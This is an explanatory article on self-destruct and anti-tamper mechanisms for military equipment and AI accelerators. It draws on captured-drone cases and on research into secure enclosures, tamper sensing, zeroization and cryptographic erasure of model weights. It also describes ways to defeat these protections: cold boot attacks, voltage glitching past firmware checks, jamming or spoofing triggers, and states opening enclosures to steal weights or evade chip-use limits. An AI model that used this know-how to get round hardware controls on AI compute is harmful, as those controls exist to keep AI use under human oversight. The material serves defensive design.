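# Self-Destruct Mechanisms for Military Hardware and AI Chips

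## What an enemy gains from captured hardware

A self-destruct mechanism is a device fitted to equipment in advance to ruin all or part of it so that a captor cannot exploit it. Some only erase data, while others crack a chip, burn through a circuit board or blow up the whole machine. Armed forces without such a mechanism have bombed their own stranded aircraft for the same reason. Weapons, radios and cipher equipment have long been candidates for self-destruct mechanisms. AI chips are a newer candidate because a single cabinet of them can contain both scarce computing power and a trained model that took months to produce.

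People also call a self-destruct mechanism a poison pill, after the suicide capsules that spies carried. The phrase can also mean a trap that attacks the captor rather than taking something away from them, such as a device that injures whoever opens the equipment or a file that infects the computer of whoever copies it.

Designers also have to decide how much to destroy. Selective destruction ruins only the parts that hold secrets or computing power, such as one chip, while broad destruction ruins the whole machine, vehicle or site. The choice depends a good deal on whether a captor could gain stored information, knowledge of the design, or use of the hardware.

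Information is whatever the device stores, such as passwords, program code and maps. Design is knowledge of how the device works. A captor gets it by taking apart a chip, radar or airframe, and can then build a copy or look for a weakness. Use means operating captured hardware that still runs.

These gains differ in how long they last and how much each additional capture adds. An army that knows it has lost a password can change it within hours, and a map of last week's route is soon out of date, but an army cannot take back a design once the enemy has learned it. One intact specimen may be enough to reveal the design, and the thousandth adds almost nothing. If the enemy wants to use the machines, each one is worth about as much as the one before.

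An enemy can gain information, a usable computer, or a design from captured hardware, and denying each takes a different kind of destruction. Erasing the memory removes the information but leaves a working computer. Breaking the processor makes the computer unusable, but the memory may still hold data. To hide a design, the owner has to destroy every part whose shape or structure reveals it, which may be most of an aircraft.

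US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, made much the same distinction between information and design in September 2026, after Iran's Revolutionary Guards took one of its underwater drones in the Strait of Hormuz. According to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*, a spokesman said that the drone was an older model that had malfunctioned, and that it had neither collected sensitive data nor carried classified sonar or radar. The spokesman had good reason to play down the loss, but if the statement is accurate, a self-destruct mechanism on that drone would have had little to protect.

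### Chips, memory and keys

Much of what is worth protecting in a modern weapon is in its chips. The black or silver square on a circuit board is mostly package, a protective casing with electrical contacts. The die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, is inside the package and is often no larger than a fingernail. Damage to the package may make a chip look ruined but leave the die unharmed.

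Volatile memory, which a computer uses as working space, loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power. Flash memory, the non-volatile type used in phones and solid-state drives, can hold data for years, even in a crashed drone with a dead battery. Anything a device will need the next time it is switched on must be stored in non-volatile memory, so a captor looks there first.

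An encryption key is a short string of bits, commonly 256, used to turn scrambled data back into readable data. If the storage holds only encrypted data and the captor cannot get the key, the captor cannot read the data, even if the hardware is intact. Encryption is therefore an obvious remedy, but the device needs access to the key to work, so the key also needs protecting.

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. A captor wants it mainly for use, since copying its design would take a factory that can make equally fine circuits, and few exist. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model on other hardware, so he does not need to keep the machine. The owner cannot make the stolen copy useless afterwards, as he could with a stolen password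 by changing it.

### A drone whose code investigators could read

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing model, flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) relay what Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators told The New York Times about the wreckage.

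The drones in these attacks carried cameras but no antenna through which an operator could steer them. About six were flying together on 6 July, and none gave off a radio signal. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. They believe an operator sent the drone towards the petrol station and its software then picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

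The investigators settled the matter by reading the drone's memory, which nobody had encrypted. It held the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. The missing antenna was not proof, because autopilots have flown to fixed coordinates for decades with nobody steering, as DroneXL points out. The Jetson was not proof either, and Ukrainian military intelligence had by then found the same module in three other Russian weapons: the V2U attack drone, a variant of the Shahed drone and a cruise missile.

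*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) and The Insider give the same account of the readable code. All four reports appear to rely on the same Ukrainian officials, so they count as one source. The Insider also cites Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who called the strike the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. Without the code, the evidence for her judgement would have been a missing antenna and a chip.

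Nearly all of what Ukraine gained here was information. The terrain images show where the Russians planned to fly. A defender can use the list of target types to decide what to guard or disguise, and the list is also evidence of what the weapon was built to do. The computer's hardware design was worth almost nothing to Ukraine, since Nvidia sells the board commercially. The board itself was worth a few hundred dollars as a usable part, or perhaps a little more to Ukraine because, Meduza reports, it is testing its own self-targeting drones in Crimea.

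A mechanism that protected only the memory would therefore have denied the investigators almost everything they gained, and encryption might have done so without destroying anything. It is unclear why the Russians left the module unprotected. They had begun flying AI-guided Molniyas only in May, and Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that the Russians were still looking for the system's mistakes.

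An attack drone's warhead can't be relied on to destroy its electronics, so it doesn't replace a self-destruct mechanism. Some of the Zaporizhzhia drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, which made them the most worth examining. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two, each with its Nvidia module inside. Even a warhead that detonated may not have been enough. Meduza attributes the readable data to the drone that struck the city, while DroneXL refers more loosely to wreckage from that strike and others. If the module did come from the drone that exploded, its memory survived the blast.

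### The Shahed, the LUCAS and the wreck in Iraq

Iran's Shahed-136 is a delta-winged drone that explodes when it hits its target. Russia has launched thousands of these drones, including its own version, at Ukraine. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office from 2022 to 2024, told Altman (2026), in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, that the United States first obtained one from Ukraine in early 2024. The proposal for an American copy reached Horowitz that May. However, a defence official quoted by Good Morning America said the acquisition happened "several years ago", which suggests an earlier date, so the public record leaves the timing unclear.

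SpektreWorks, a company in Arizona, used the Iranian design to build a drone about three metres long that can carry up to 18 kilograms for about six hours. Sandboxx, a military news site, quotes the firm's description of it as reverse-engineered for "authentic threat emulation", which suggests that it began as a stand-in for the Shahed in exercises. Horowitz put the early government funding at tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for the Pentagon. The armed version became the LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, which costs about $35,000 apiece. The Navy test-launched one from a ship in December 2025, and on 28 February 2026 Central Command announced its first use in combat, against Iran. The command described the drones as "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones", according to *U.S. military gives Iran a taste of its own medicine* (Ma, 2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper,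 said a few days later that "we captured it, pulled the guts out", sent it to America and were now firing it at the Iranians, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper* (2026).

If Horowitz's dates are right, the copy was first launched in combat about two years after the first specimen was obtained. Erasing every byte on board the Shahed would not have prevented this, because the value lay in the design, meaning the cheap airframe, the engine and how they were put together. To protect that design, Iran would have needed broad destruction of practically every Shahed that came down, including those Russia fired, since a single failure was enough to allow copying. Copying also depends on what the copier can build. Horowitz notes that firms can make such drones with modified commercial manufacturing, which is not true of an advanced chip.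 The practice is old, and according to Sandboxx, American engineers reverse-engineered the German V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War and built the JB-2 missile from it. Iran itself seems to have borrowed from German designs and engines for the Shahed.

The copy was itself on the ground within days of its first combat use. A video that circulated on 2 March 2026 showed people in Iraq around a nearly complete drone. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As "Indispensable" By U.S. Admiral*, wrote only that it was "said to show" a LUCAS, and NDTV's *Did US Kamikaze Drone Fail Mission?* was similarly cautious. The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP, 2026), a database in which specialists identify weapons from photographs, however, lists the drone in an image of the same date as a LUCAS. It describes a white square object, attached by a cable, that appears to be an antenna for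 Starlink, the satellite internet service. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, replied that the LUCAS uses Starshield, a related network for governments.

Iran would learn little from the airframe. The parts the Americans added are more interesting: the satellite link, the radios through which several drones coordinate in flight, the software, and any keys that let the drone join the network. All of this is in the electronics, most of which would fit in a small box, so selective destruction could protect it at far less cost than blowing up the aircraft. It is unclear who ended up with the wreck or whether anyone read its memory.

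An owner can also leave the sensitive part out of hardware it sends into the field. OSMP lists another downed LUCAS, from 13 July 2026, with no visible satellite antenna, and its analysts conclude that the drone was built differently. Central Command's photographs from November 2025 already showed two configurations side by side, so the evidence does not support reading the difference as a response to the loss in Iraq. More losses have probably followed. DeCamp (2026), in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*, reports an Iranian claim to have brought one down over Bandar Abbas on 25 October, after an earlier one in July; the United States had not confirmed the October loss at the time. Horowitz calls these drones "pretty easy to shoot down", so their designers have to assume that the enemy will be able to examine them.

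### What counts as destroyed

"Destroyed" can mean that the equipment is unusable, that its data is unreadable, or that nobody can reconstruct the data or the design from what remains. A device can meet one of these tests and fail another. Investigators read the memory of the Molniya drones that crashed, although the drones could never fly again. A wiped AI accelerator contains no secrets, but its new owner can still use it. A power surge can burn out a die and still leave enough of its circuit pattern for a laboratory to trace under a microscope.

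The condition of the silicon inside a chip can't be judged from soot on its package. Ukrainian military intelligence published a photograph, reproduced by DroneXL, of a Jetson module from a downed drone. The module is charred and coated in soot, but its package is still legible.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, publishes limits on how large the fragments of a destroyed storage device can be. The limits appear in its lists of machines evaluated for grinding up storage devices, including those that held top-secret material. A machine for solid-state storage must leave no piece with an edge longer than 2 millimetres. One undated list also limits each piece of a memory chip to 4 square millimetres, so a die one centimetre square would have to be broken into at least 25 fragments.

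Manufacturers now pack more than 10 gigabits onto a square millimetre of flash memory, so a fragment of four square millimetres can hold more than 5 gigabytes. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes and would easily fit. The limit on fragment size therefore presumably rests on the difficulty of reading a piece that has lost the wiring a working chip uses to find and sense each memory cell. That difficulty depends on current laboratory techniques, and the NSA says it continuously studies data recovery and updates its guidance as needed.

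Meeting the NSA's limit also requires an approved machine, a power supply and time to feed the storage through it, which a soldier or a drone will seldom have. The limit is a standard for making data unreadable, and the other aims can be much easier to meet. An owner who only wants to stop a captor from using an AI accelerator does not need to reduce it to 2-millimetre grains, because a die cracked across its main circuits will not compute again.

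## Detecting capture and firing in time

A self-destruct mechanism has to finish before the captor gets anything useful. It has five steps: sense, decide, arm, fire and confirm. Sensing means measuring something that changes when an enemy takes or opens the equipment, such as the light inside a casing. Deciding means comparing the measurement with a preset rule. Arming removes the safety that prevents firing in everyday use, and often happens well before any capture, for instance when a vehicle leaves its base. Firing starts the erasure or destruction. Confirming means checking whether that worked, so that the owner of a lost radio knows whether to change the keys in all the others.

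A failure at any of the first four steps leaves the equipment intact. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole mechanism works only about 81% of the time. The mechanism must also fire in time. A drone that comes down in a field may take days to reach a laboratory, but someone who has opened a running computer may need only seconds, so a trigger that is fast enough for the drone can be far too slow for the computer.

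### Triggers and what defeats them

A crew member can recognise a hopeless situation that no sensor would register, but the crew may be dead, wounded, gone or out of time. A manual trigger works best when there is no urgency. The IBM 4764, a plug-in card that protects encryption keys, has a jumper wire that serves as one. According to IBM, a user who does not want secrets to leave the site can remove the wire before the card goes for repair, and the card then erases itself.

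A radio command lets someone trigger destruction from a distance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, included radio commands among the triggers in VAPR, its programme for vanishing battlefield electronics, along with timers and changes in the surroundings, according to Defense One's *DARPA aims to turn computer chips into dust*. An enemy can jam the command, and a drone with a broken antenna or a flat battery won't receive it. An enemy who forged the command could also destroy an army's equipment without capturing any.

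Some designers rule out remote firing altogether. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme called flexHEG, which seals AI chips in a casing with a small processor that checks how people use them. The casing would have a tamper response, an automatic action triggered when sensors detect someone opening or probing the device. The design keeps this response entirely separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This also means that an owner about to lose such a chip could not use the tamper response to destroy it from afar.

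A timer needs no radio link, so jamming does not affect it. However, it gives no protection until it runs out, and it will destroy equipment still in friendly hands if a mission takes longer than planned. A dead battery or a stopped clock defeats it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the scheme, therefore puts the clock under tamper detection.

A loss-of-contact trigger fires when an expected message fails to arrive. Jamming, which would block a radio command, sets off this trigger, so an enemy with a jammer could destroy equipment he could not capture. A tunnel or a broken relay could also set it off by accident. It therefore makes more sense to tie loss of contact to a response the owner can undo. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working if it misses a software update due every three months. This would not ruin the chip, but a captor might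 be able to use it for nearly three months before it stopped.

Position triggers fire the self-destruct mechanism, or block the equipment from working, outside a permitted area. Most military equipment would get its position from satellite navigation, whose signals are weak enough to jam or imitate. A false position can stop the mechanism from firing in enemy hands or set it off in friendly ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative for AI chips in data centres, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Network delays can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. The method works only if the chip is online and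 its signing key stays secret.

An impact trigger fires in a crash. Its designer has to set the shock threshold above any rough landing or careless unloading and below any real crash, which may be impossible. The trigger also won't fire if the hardware is captured without a crash, as when Iran seized the American underwater drone.

An intrusion trigger fires when someone opens or drills into the casing. Because it responds to the act that exposes the secrets, it works without information about who holds the device or where it is. But it fires late, when the captor may already have the device on a laboratory bench and plenty of time to plan. It also doesn't stop a captor from using the device with the casing shut.

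### Inside a secure enclosure

A secure enclosure is a sensor-lined casing around a chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. *Part II* of the flexHEG study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such an enclosure might protect an AI accelerator. Designs usually start with a conductive mesh, a thin track that winds back and forth through the casing wall so closely that a hole would probably damage it. A circuit inside continuously measures the track's resistance, which jumps if the track breaks. Another design measures capacitance, the track's capacity to hold electric charge, which shifts when the conductor changes shape. In both designs, the circuit reports an intrusion if the reading differs greatly from its normal value.

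Other sensors detect conditions that a mesh would miss. A light sensor responds when the casing opens. Temperature and voltage sensors matter because electronics, including the sensors' own circuits, are unreliable outside their rated limits. Petrie and Aarne add detectors for radiation, laser light and sudden changes of temperature. IBM's 4758 card used a similar combination earlier. According to Tech Monitor, the card erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold, and it was the first product to reach the top level of FIPS 140-1, the American government's standard for cryptographic devices.

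A single alarm circuit would be an obvious target, since disabling it would disable the whole tamper response. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest a distributed network of sensors, each able to trigger the response on its own. They also recommend a battery to keep the sensors working if someone disconnects the external power.

The battery can then fail too, and the result depends on the kind of destruction. IBM warns that removing battery power from the 4767, a later card in the same family, erases its protected memory and leaves the card permanently inoperable. A flat battery in this card therefore causes a false firing, meaning destruction when no capture was under way. A mechanism that burns or cracks a chip needs stored energy, so a flat battery causes a missed capture, in which the mechanism fires too late or not at all. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a capacitor, which stores a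 small electric charge, to trigger the response when the battery is nearly empty.

Some products don't rely on a battery to protect their keys. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, the battery in one of its USB key-storage modules has no effect on the keys, and tamper detection works only while the module is switched on. When it is off, the keys are protected by epoxy resin and a login requirement. Another battery-free option is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which here derives a secret key from random manufacturing variations in the casing. Damage to the casing changes the measurements, so the key can no longer be derived. Petrie and Aarne caution that deriving a key this way might take seconds, while some attacks require a response closer to a millisecond, so they would pair the PUF with active sensors.

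### What the Anti-Tamper Radio detected

Wrapping a mesh around something as large as a server is difficult and expensive. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, used radio waves instead. They put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz travelled from one to the other. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so the received pattern is a fingerprint of the interior. The system records one fingerprint while the case is known to be intact, compares later ones with it, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

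Staat and colleagues drilled holes in the lid and had a robot lower metal needles through them. In an empty box, the system detected needles only 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres inside. The harder test used 1-millimetre needles, lowered 40 millimetres into a running server with its fans turning and its processors alternating between idling and full load for ten days. The researchers set the threshold just high enough that no ordinary reading counted as an attack. A laboratory instrument then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

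Those scores cover only part of the server. A needle could reach 170 positions, but the researchers tested only those in the region that the antennas covered well. If the system had missed every untested position, the laboratory instrument's score would drop from about 98 per cent to about 68. Staat and colleagues say that protecting the rest would take more antennas. They also kept the measuring equipment outside the case and tested no other kind of intrusion, so the experiment supports the principle more than any particular product.

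The prototype was also slow. One reading took about 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap radios. Because the system averaged ten readings, a decision would have taken between two and seven seconds, though the researchers had not tried to optimise the speed.

### False firing against missed capture

A low threshold catches faint signs of intrusion but also reacts to a fan or a warm afternoon. Raising it stops those false alarms but lets more intrusions through. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a desktop computer in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. This time they used only a narrow band of frequencies. They pushed a 0.3-millimetre needle 20 millimetres into the case at 250 positions, then switched on a fan.

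| Condition | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, threshold unchanged | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, threshold raised | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, threshold unchanged, reflector tuned | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, threshold reset, reflector tuned | 0% | 23% |

The reflector in the last two rows is a panel of 64 small elements that change how radio waves bounce around the case. The researchers tuned it to cancel most of the fan's effect, which nearly restored the performance the system had with the fan off. Moving the threshold, by contrast, only reduced one error by increasing the other. Better sensing can reduce both errors at once, but any given sensor still has this trade-off.

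The false-alarm figures are shares of readings, so a mechanism that took one reading a second, with 2.4 per cent of them false alarms, would destroy its own equipment after about 42 seconds on average. The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the threshold at the largest reading they had seen without a needle, which guarantees zero false alarms in the same data. Ten days on a server is also too short to rule out occasional false firing, since a device that fires falsely once a month on average has about a 70 per cent chance of getting through ten days without doing so.

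An owner who has to choose a threshold needs to put a cost on each error. Suppose that a field computer costs $40,000 to replace, and that its contents would cost the owner $1 million in enemy hands. The expected cost per year is then

(false firings per year × $40,000) + (chance of capture × share of captures missed × $1 million).

The invented figures below compare three thresholds at three levels of annual capture risk: 1 in 2,000 at a depot, 1 in 50 in a patrol area, and 1 in 2 at the front.

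| Threshold | False firings per year | Captures missed | Cost in depot | Cost on patrol | Cost at front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 5% | $8,025 | $9,000 | $33,000 |
| Middle | 0.02 | 15% | $875 | $3,800 | $75,800 |
| High | 0.001 | 60% | $340 | $12,040 | $300,040 |
| No mechanism | 0 | 100% | $500 | $20,000 | $500,000 |

On patrol, the middle threshold is best, even though more than half of its firings would be mistakes (about 2 false firings per 100 years against 1.7 real ones). At the front, the low threshold is best. In the depot, the middle threshold is worse than having no mechanism, because there is almost nothing for it to prevent. These calculations assume that a false firing ruins only the computer. If it could also burn the crew, a false firing would do much more harm, and the best threshold would be higher.

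False firings happen to ordinary commercial equipment. IBM warns in the installation manual for the 4769 card that a sensor set off "by tampering or accident" makes the card permanently inoperable. A bank can keep a spare card, but a military unit that depends on one radio may have no replacement. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even rare false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of AI chips.

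### Safe-and-arm logic

The example suggests that no single threshold suits a computer that spends most of the year in a depot and a month at the front. Safe-and-arm logic addresses this by requiring independent conditions to be met before anything can fire. Fuzes in shells and missiles have long worked this way. A fuze may stay locked until it senses two separate effects of a launch, such as acceleration and spin, so dropping the shell meets at most one condition. A self-destruct mechanism could likewise stay safe until a crew member arms it on leaving base, and then fire only if someone opens the casing.

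Suppose each sensor detects 90 per cent of captures and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of months. Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false firings to 0.01 per cent of months, but detection falls to 81 per cent. Letting either one fire the mechanism raises detection to 99 per cent and false firings to about 2 per cent. Requiring any two of three sensors to agree gives about 97 per cent detection and 0.03 per cent false firings, both better than with a single sensor.

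This arithmetic holds only if the sensors fail independently, which they often don't. A freezing night, a rough truck ride or a failing shared battery can disturb all of them at once. Sensors that measure different things and have separate power supplies fail more independently than three copies of the same part.

Safe-and-arm logic also conflicts with Petrie and Aarne's design, in which any one sensor can trigger the response. If two sensors must agree, disabling one may disable the mechanism. One compromise is to require more evidence for more destructive responses. A single abnormal reading could cause a pause, as in the Thales module, which shuts down while its temperature or voltage is outside the normal range. Erasing keys that the owner can reload might also need only one sensor, while burning the chip would need two or more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a similar approach for power,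 in which removing a large battery outside the protected area would start a delay long enough for maintenance, and a smaller battery inside would trigger the response only after that delay. They also recommend mechanisms that cross-check and trigger one another, partly so that an attacker can't study each one in isolation.

### How strong the best enclosures are

Petrie and Aarne judged in 2025 that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to defeat, based on the public literature, but that states can probably defeat them. They could not estimate a state's cost per device. At the time, four devices made by IBM and Private Machines held the top FIPS 140 rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM card. The evidence is thin because manufacturers publish little about their defences, and a state that had found a way in would have good reason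 to keep it secret.

Heat makes AI chips harder to protect. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, while AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts. A single Nvidia B200 can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release while still keeping attackers out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of security requirements, calls for accelerators to protect AI models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. If Petrie and Aarne are right, no enclosure on the market could be relied on to meet that requirement against a state.

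An enclosure that a state can open may still be useful, depending on what the state wants. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data may require compromising only one device, while evading limits on chip use could require modifying thousands or millions. If opening each enclosure without ruining the chip cost $100,000, that would be a small price for the weights of a leading AI model. Opening the enclosures of 10,000 chips would cost $1 billion, probably more than the chips are worth, though the cost per chip would fall if the state made its method routine.

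It is therefore risky to protect secrets only with a trigger that fires when someone opens the casing. A captor with a good laboratory may be able to keep that trigger from firing, but he has less control over what happened before the device reached him. This strengthens the case for triggers that act earlier, such as a crew member's order or a missed message, even though they cause more false firings. False firings are easier to accept if the early response only erases data that the owner can reload.

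It also makes the last step, confirmation, more important. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that the owner investigate any accelerator that misses one. A missed signal could mean that the mechanism fired, that the power failed or that an enemy has the device and the secrets in it. A cautious owner assumes an enemy has them and replaces every key the device held. There is no such remedy for stolen model weights, so a mechanism that protects them has to work before the owner knows whether it was needed.

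## Erasing keys, code and model weights

Erasure is the easiest kind of destruction to undo, because an owner who has kept a copy can reload the data after a false alarm. It can also be slow. If a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes on a drive that writes 5 gigabytes a second, overwriting them takes 20 seconds, and a captor who cuts the power after 10 seconds still has half of them.

Cryptographic erasure is much faster. The server encrypts the weights before storing them and keeps the key in a small separate memory. Once it destroys the key, nobody can read any of the 100 gigabytes, even though the encrypted data is still on the drive. At 5 gigabytes a second, overwriting a 256-bit key would take about six billionths of a second, but real devices take longer to carry out the command. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft for the American standards agency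 NIST, puts the usual time at a fraction of a second. SNIA, a trade association for the data-storage industry, gives a few seconds. The amount of data makes almost no difference, because the key for a one-terabyte model would still be only 32 bytes long. Overwriting the model itself on the same drive would take 200 seconds.

Cryptographic erasure also needs very little energy. A drive that draws 10 watts uses 200 joules in 20 seconds of overwriting. A circuit that erases a key by drawing 10 watts for a millisecond uses a hundredth of a joule, which a small capacitor can supply after a captor cuts the power.

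Even a partly erased key may be useless to a captor. Someone who recovered half of a 256-bit key would still have 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities to try, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second.

### What the owner has to do beforehand

Cryptographic erasure works only if the data were encrypted from the start. The Jetson modules in the Russian drones held unencrypted data, so there was no key to erase. Turning encryption on later may not help, because overwriting a file on a flash drive can leave the old data in place. Flash cells wear out after a limited number of writes, so the drive spreads writes across all its cells and keeps some spare, and the new data may go into different cells from the old. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if sensitive data were ever stored on the drive unencrypted, or if nobody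 knows whether they were. Self-encrypting drives avoid the problem because the user cannot turn their encryption off.

The same feature of flash makes overwriting unreliable as well as slow. Most solid-state drives have a built-in command that erases the cells directly, including the spare ones, and SNIA says erasing a whole drive this way takes seconds to minutes. But a drive damaged in a crash may not respond to any command. Chandramouli and Hibbard also warn that emergency measures such as shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable in a laboratory. Those parts are useless if the drive held only encrypted data and the key is gone.

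Every copy of the key must be destroyed, including backups. A backup lets the owner recover the data if the mechanism fires by mistake, but a captor who finds it can read everything. NIST's final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in September 2025, clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. An AI developer may not need a backup key, because it can send a fresh copy of the weights from its own data centre. Giving each device a different key also helps prevent one undetected capture from exposing the whole fleet.

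A captor can keep the encrypted data for years in the hope that someone breaks the cipher. A list of informants could be dangerous for decades, but the risk matters little for last week's patrol route, and probably not much for model weights, since newer models soon overtake them.

### Zeroization in security modules

Zeroization is the rapid erasure of secret keys and other critical data from a device. IBM (2023) describes zeroization in its 4770, a successor to the security cards discussed earlier. The card keeps its long-term private keys in flash memory, encrypted with a master key. The master key is stored in a small battery-backed memory built for fast erasure. If the sensors detect penetration, a severe overvoltage or an extreme temperature, a circuit overwrites this memory with zeros or random values in less than a millisecond. The private keys remain in flash but can no longer be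 decrypted.

The card's hardware does this without involving its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. This is a sensible precaution because altered firmware could skip the erasure. Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker can sometimes get altered firmware past a chip's start-up check by disturbing the supply voltage at the right instant.

The battery preserves the master key while the card is unplugged and also powers the erasure. The card treats a battery voltage below about 2.4 volts as an attack, presumably so that it can clear the key while it still has enough charge. It also clears the key if its temperature in storage falls below about −38 °C. Memory holds data longer when cold, so an attacker might otherwise freeze the card to preserve the key before cutting its power. However, a card left outdoors in an Arctic winter could lose its keys without being attacked.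 If the temperature falls below 0 °C or rises above 83 °C during use, the card keeps its secrets but stops working until the temperature returns to normal.

The 4770 met the top level of FIPS 140-2. The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, also has four levels. The table combines summaries of FIPS 140-3 from the testing laboratory atsec (*High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements*, 2020) and the chipmaker AMD (*Physical Security*, 2024).

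| Level | Physical protection | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | An operator may do it by following a procedure |
| 2 | Opaque casing that shows signs of tampering | The module must indicate when erasure is complete |
| 3 | Hard casing, with sensors at removable covers and doors | Tampering there triggers immediate erasure of unprotected secrets |
| 4 | Sensors covering the whole casing | Tampering anywhere triggers it, and a full erasure returns the module to its factory state |

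For equipment that an enemy may capture, the most important difference is between Levels 3 and 4. A captor with a workshop can drill through a module's wall instead of opening its door, and can also heat, cool or overload the module. According to atsec, a Level 4 module must respond to abnormal temperature and voltage, while a Level 3 module may instead pass tests showing that such conditions do not compromise it.

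The completion signal required from Level 2 upwards corresponds to the confirmation step described earlier, but a distant owner will not receive it unless the device can transmit it. The standard covers keys, passwords and similar secrets, not terabytes of weights. A Level 4 module therefore protects a model only if the weights outside it are encrypted and their key is inside.

### Keys that need no battery

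A device can derive its key from a physically unclonable function (PUF) in its casing. It recalculates the key at each start from measurements such as small differences in capacitance from point to point, so the key isn't stored in memory while the device is off. Drilling into the casing changes these measurements, which destroys the key.

However, no two measurements are identical, so the device has to correct small errors. Suppose a casing yields 1,000 bits, and up to 50 of them change between a freezing night and a hot afternoon. The device must then be able to correct 50 wrong bits. A captor who works at a steady, mild temperature could drill a hole that alters 30 bits and still get the key. A design that tolerated fewer errors would detect the hole, but it might also lock out its owner in very cold or hot weather.

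Orosa, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CODIC*, measured this kind of variation across 136 memory chips from three manufacturers, using a PUF based on differences between a chip's cells. With no error correction, a check that required an exact match would have rejected a genuine chip 0.64 per cent of the time. At that rate, a field computer that started once a day would fail the check about twice a year, although it could try again. A PUF inside a chip also protects less than one in the casing, because it survives when someone opens the box. The captor might then be able to switch the chip on and have it produce the key.

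Even a casing PUF protects the key only while the device is off. Once the device calculates the key, it holds a copy in working memory, and drilling through the casing does not erase that copy. A running device therefore needs sensors and active zeroization.

### What remains in a running machine

An AI accelerator normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can calculate with them, so while the model is running, its weights sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. If the owner destroys the storage key then, the copy on the drive becomes unreadable, but a captor who keeps the machine running may still be able to read the copy in memory. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia lets other companies' devices access an accelerator's memory directly, though its confidential-computing mode, which isolates a workload from the rest of the server, blocked this when they wrote.

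The owner therefore has to clear the memory as well, which can be quick if the machine still works. An Nvidia B200, which has roughly 192 gigabytes of memory and can move roughly 8 terabytes a second, could in principle overwrite all of its memory in about 24 milliseconds.

Cutting the power is simpler but takes longer to work. DRAM, the common type of working memory, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every cell many times a second. Orosa and colleagues report that data can last for seconds or even minutes after the power goes off, and longer in the cold. In a cold boot attack, someone cuts the power, quickly moves the memory to another computer and reads what is left.

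Some memory cells lose their charge very slowly. For their PUF experiment, Orosa and colleagues tried to drain the cells by switching off the refresh for 48 hours. Even then, they could not confirm that every cell had drained, and the unconfirmed share ranged from 1 to 66 per cent depending on the chip. They left the power on, so the result does not show how long a captor has to recover data after a power cut. But it is a reason not to assume that a memory is blank just because it has gone hours without a refresh.

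### Memory that wipes itself at power-on

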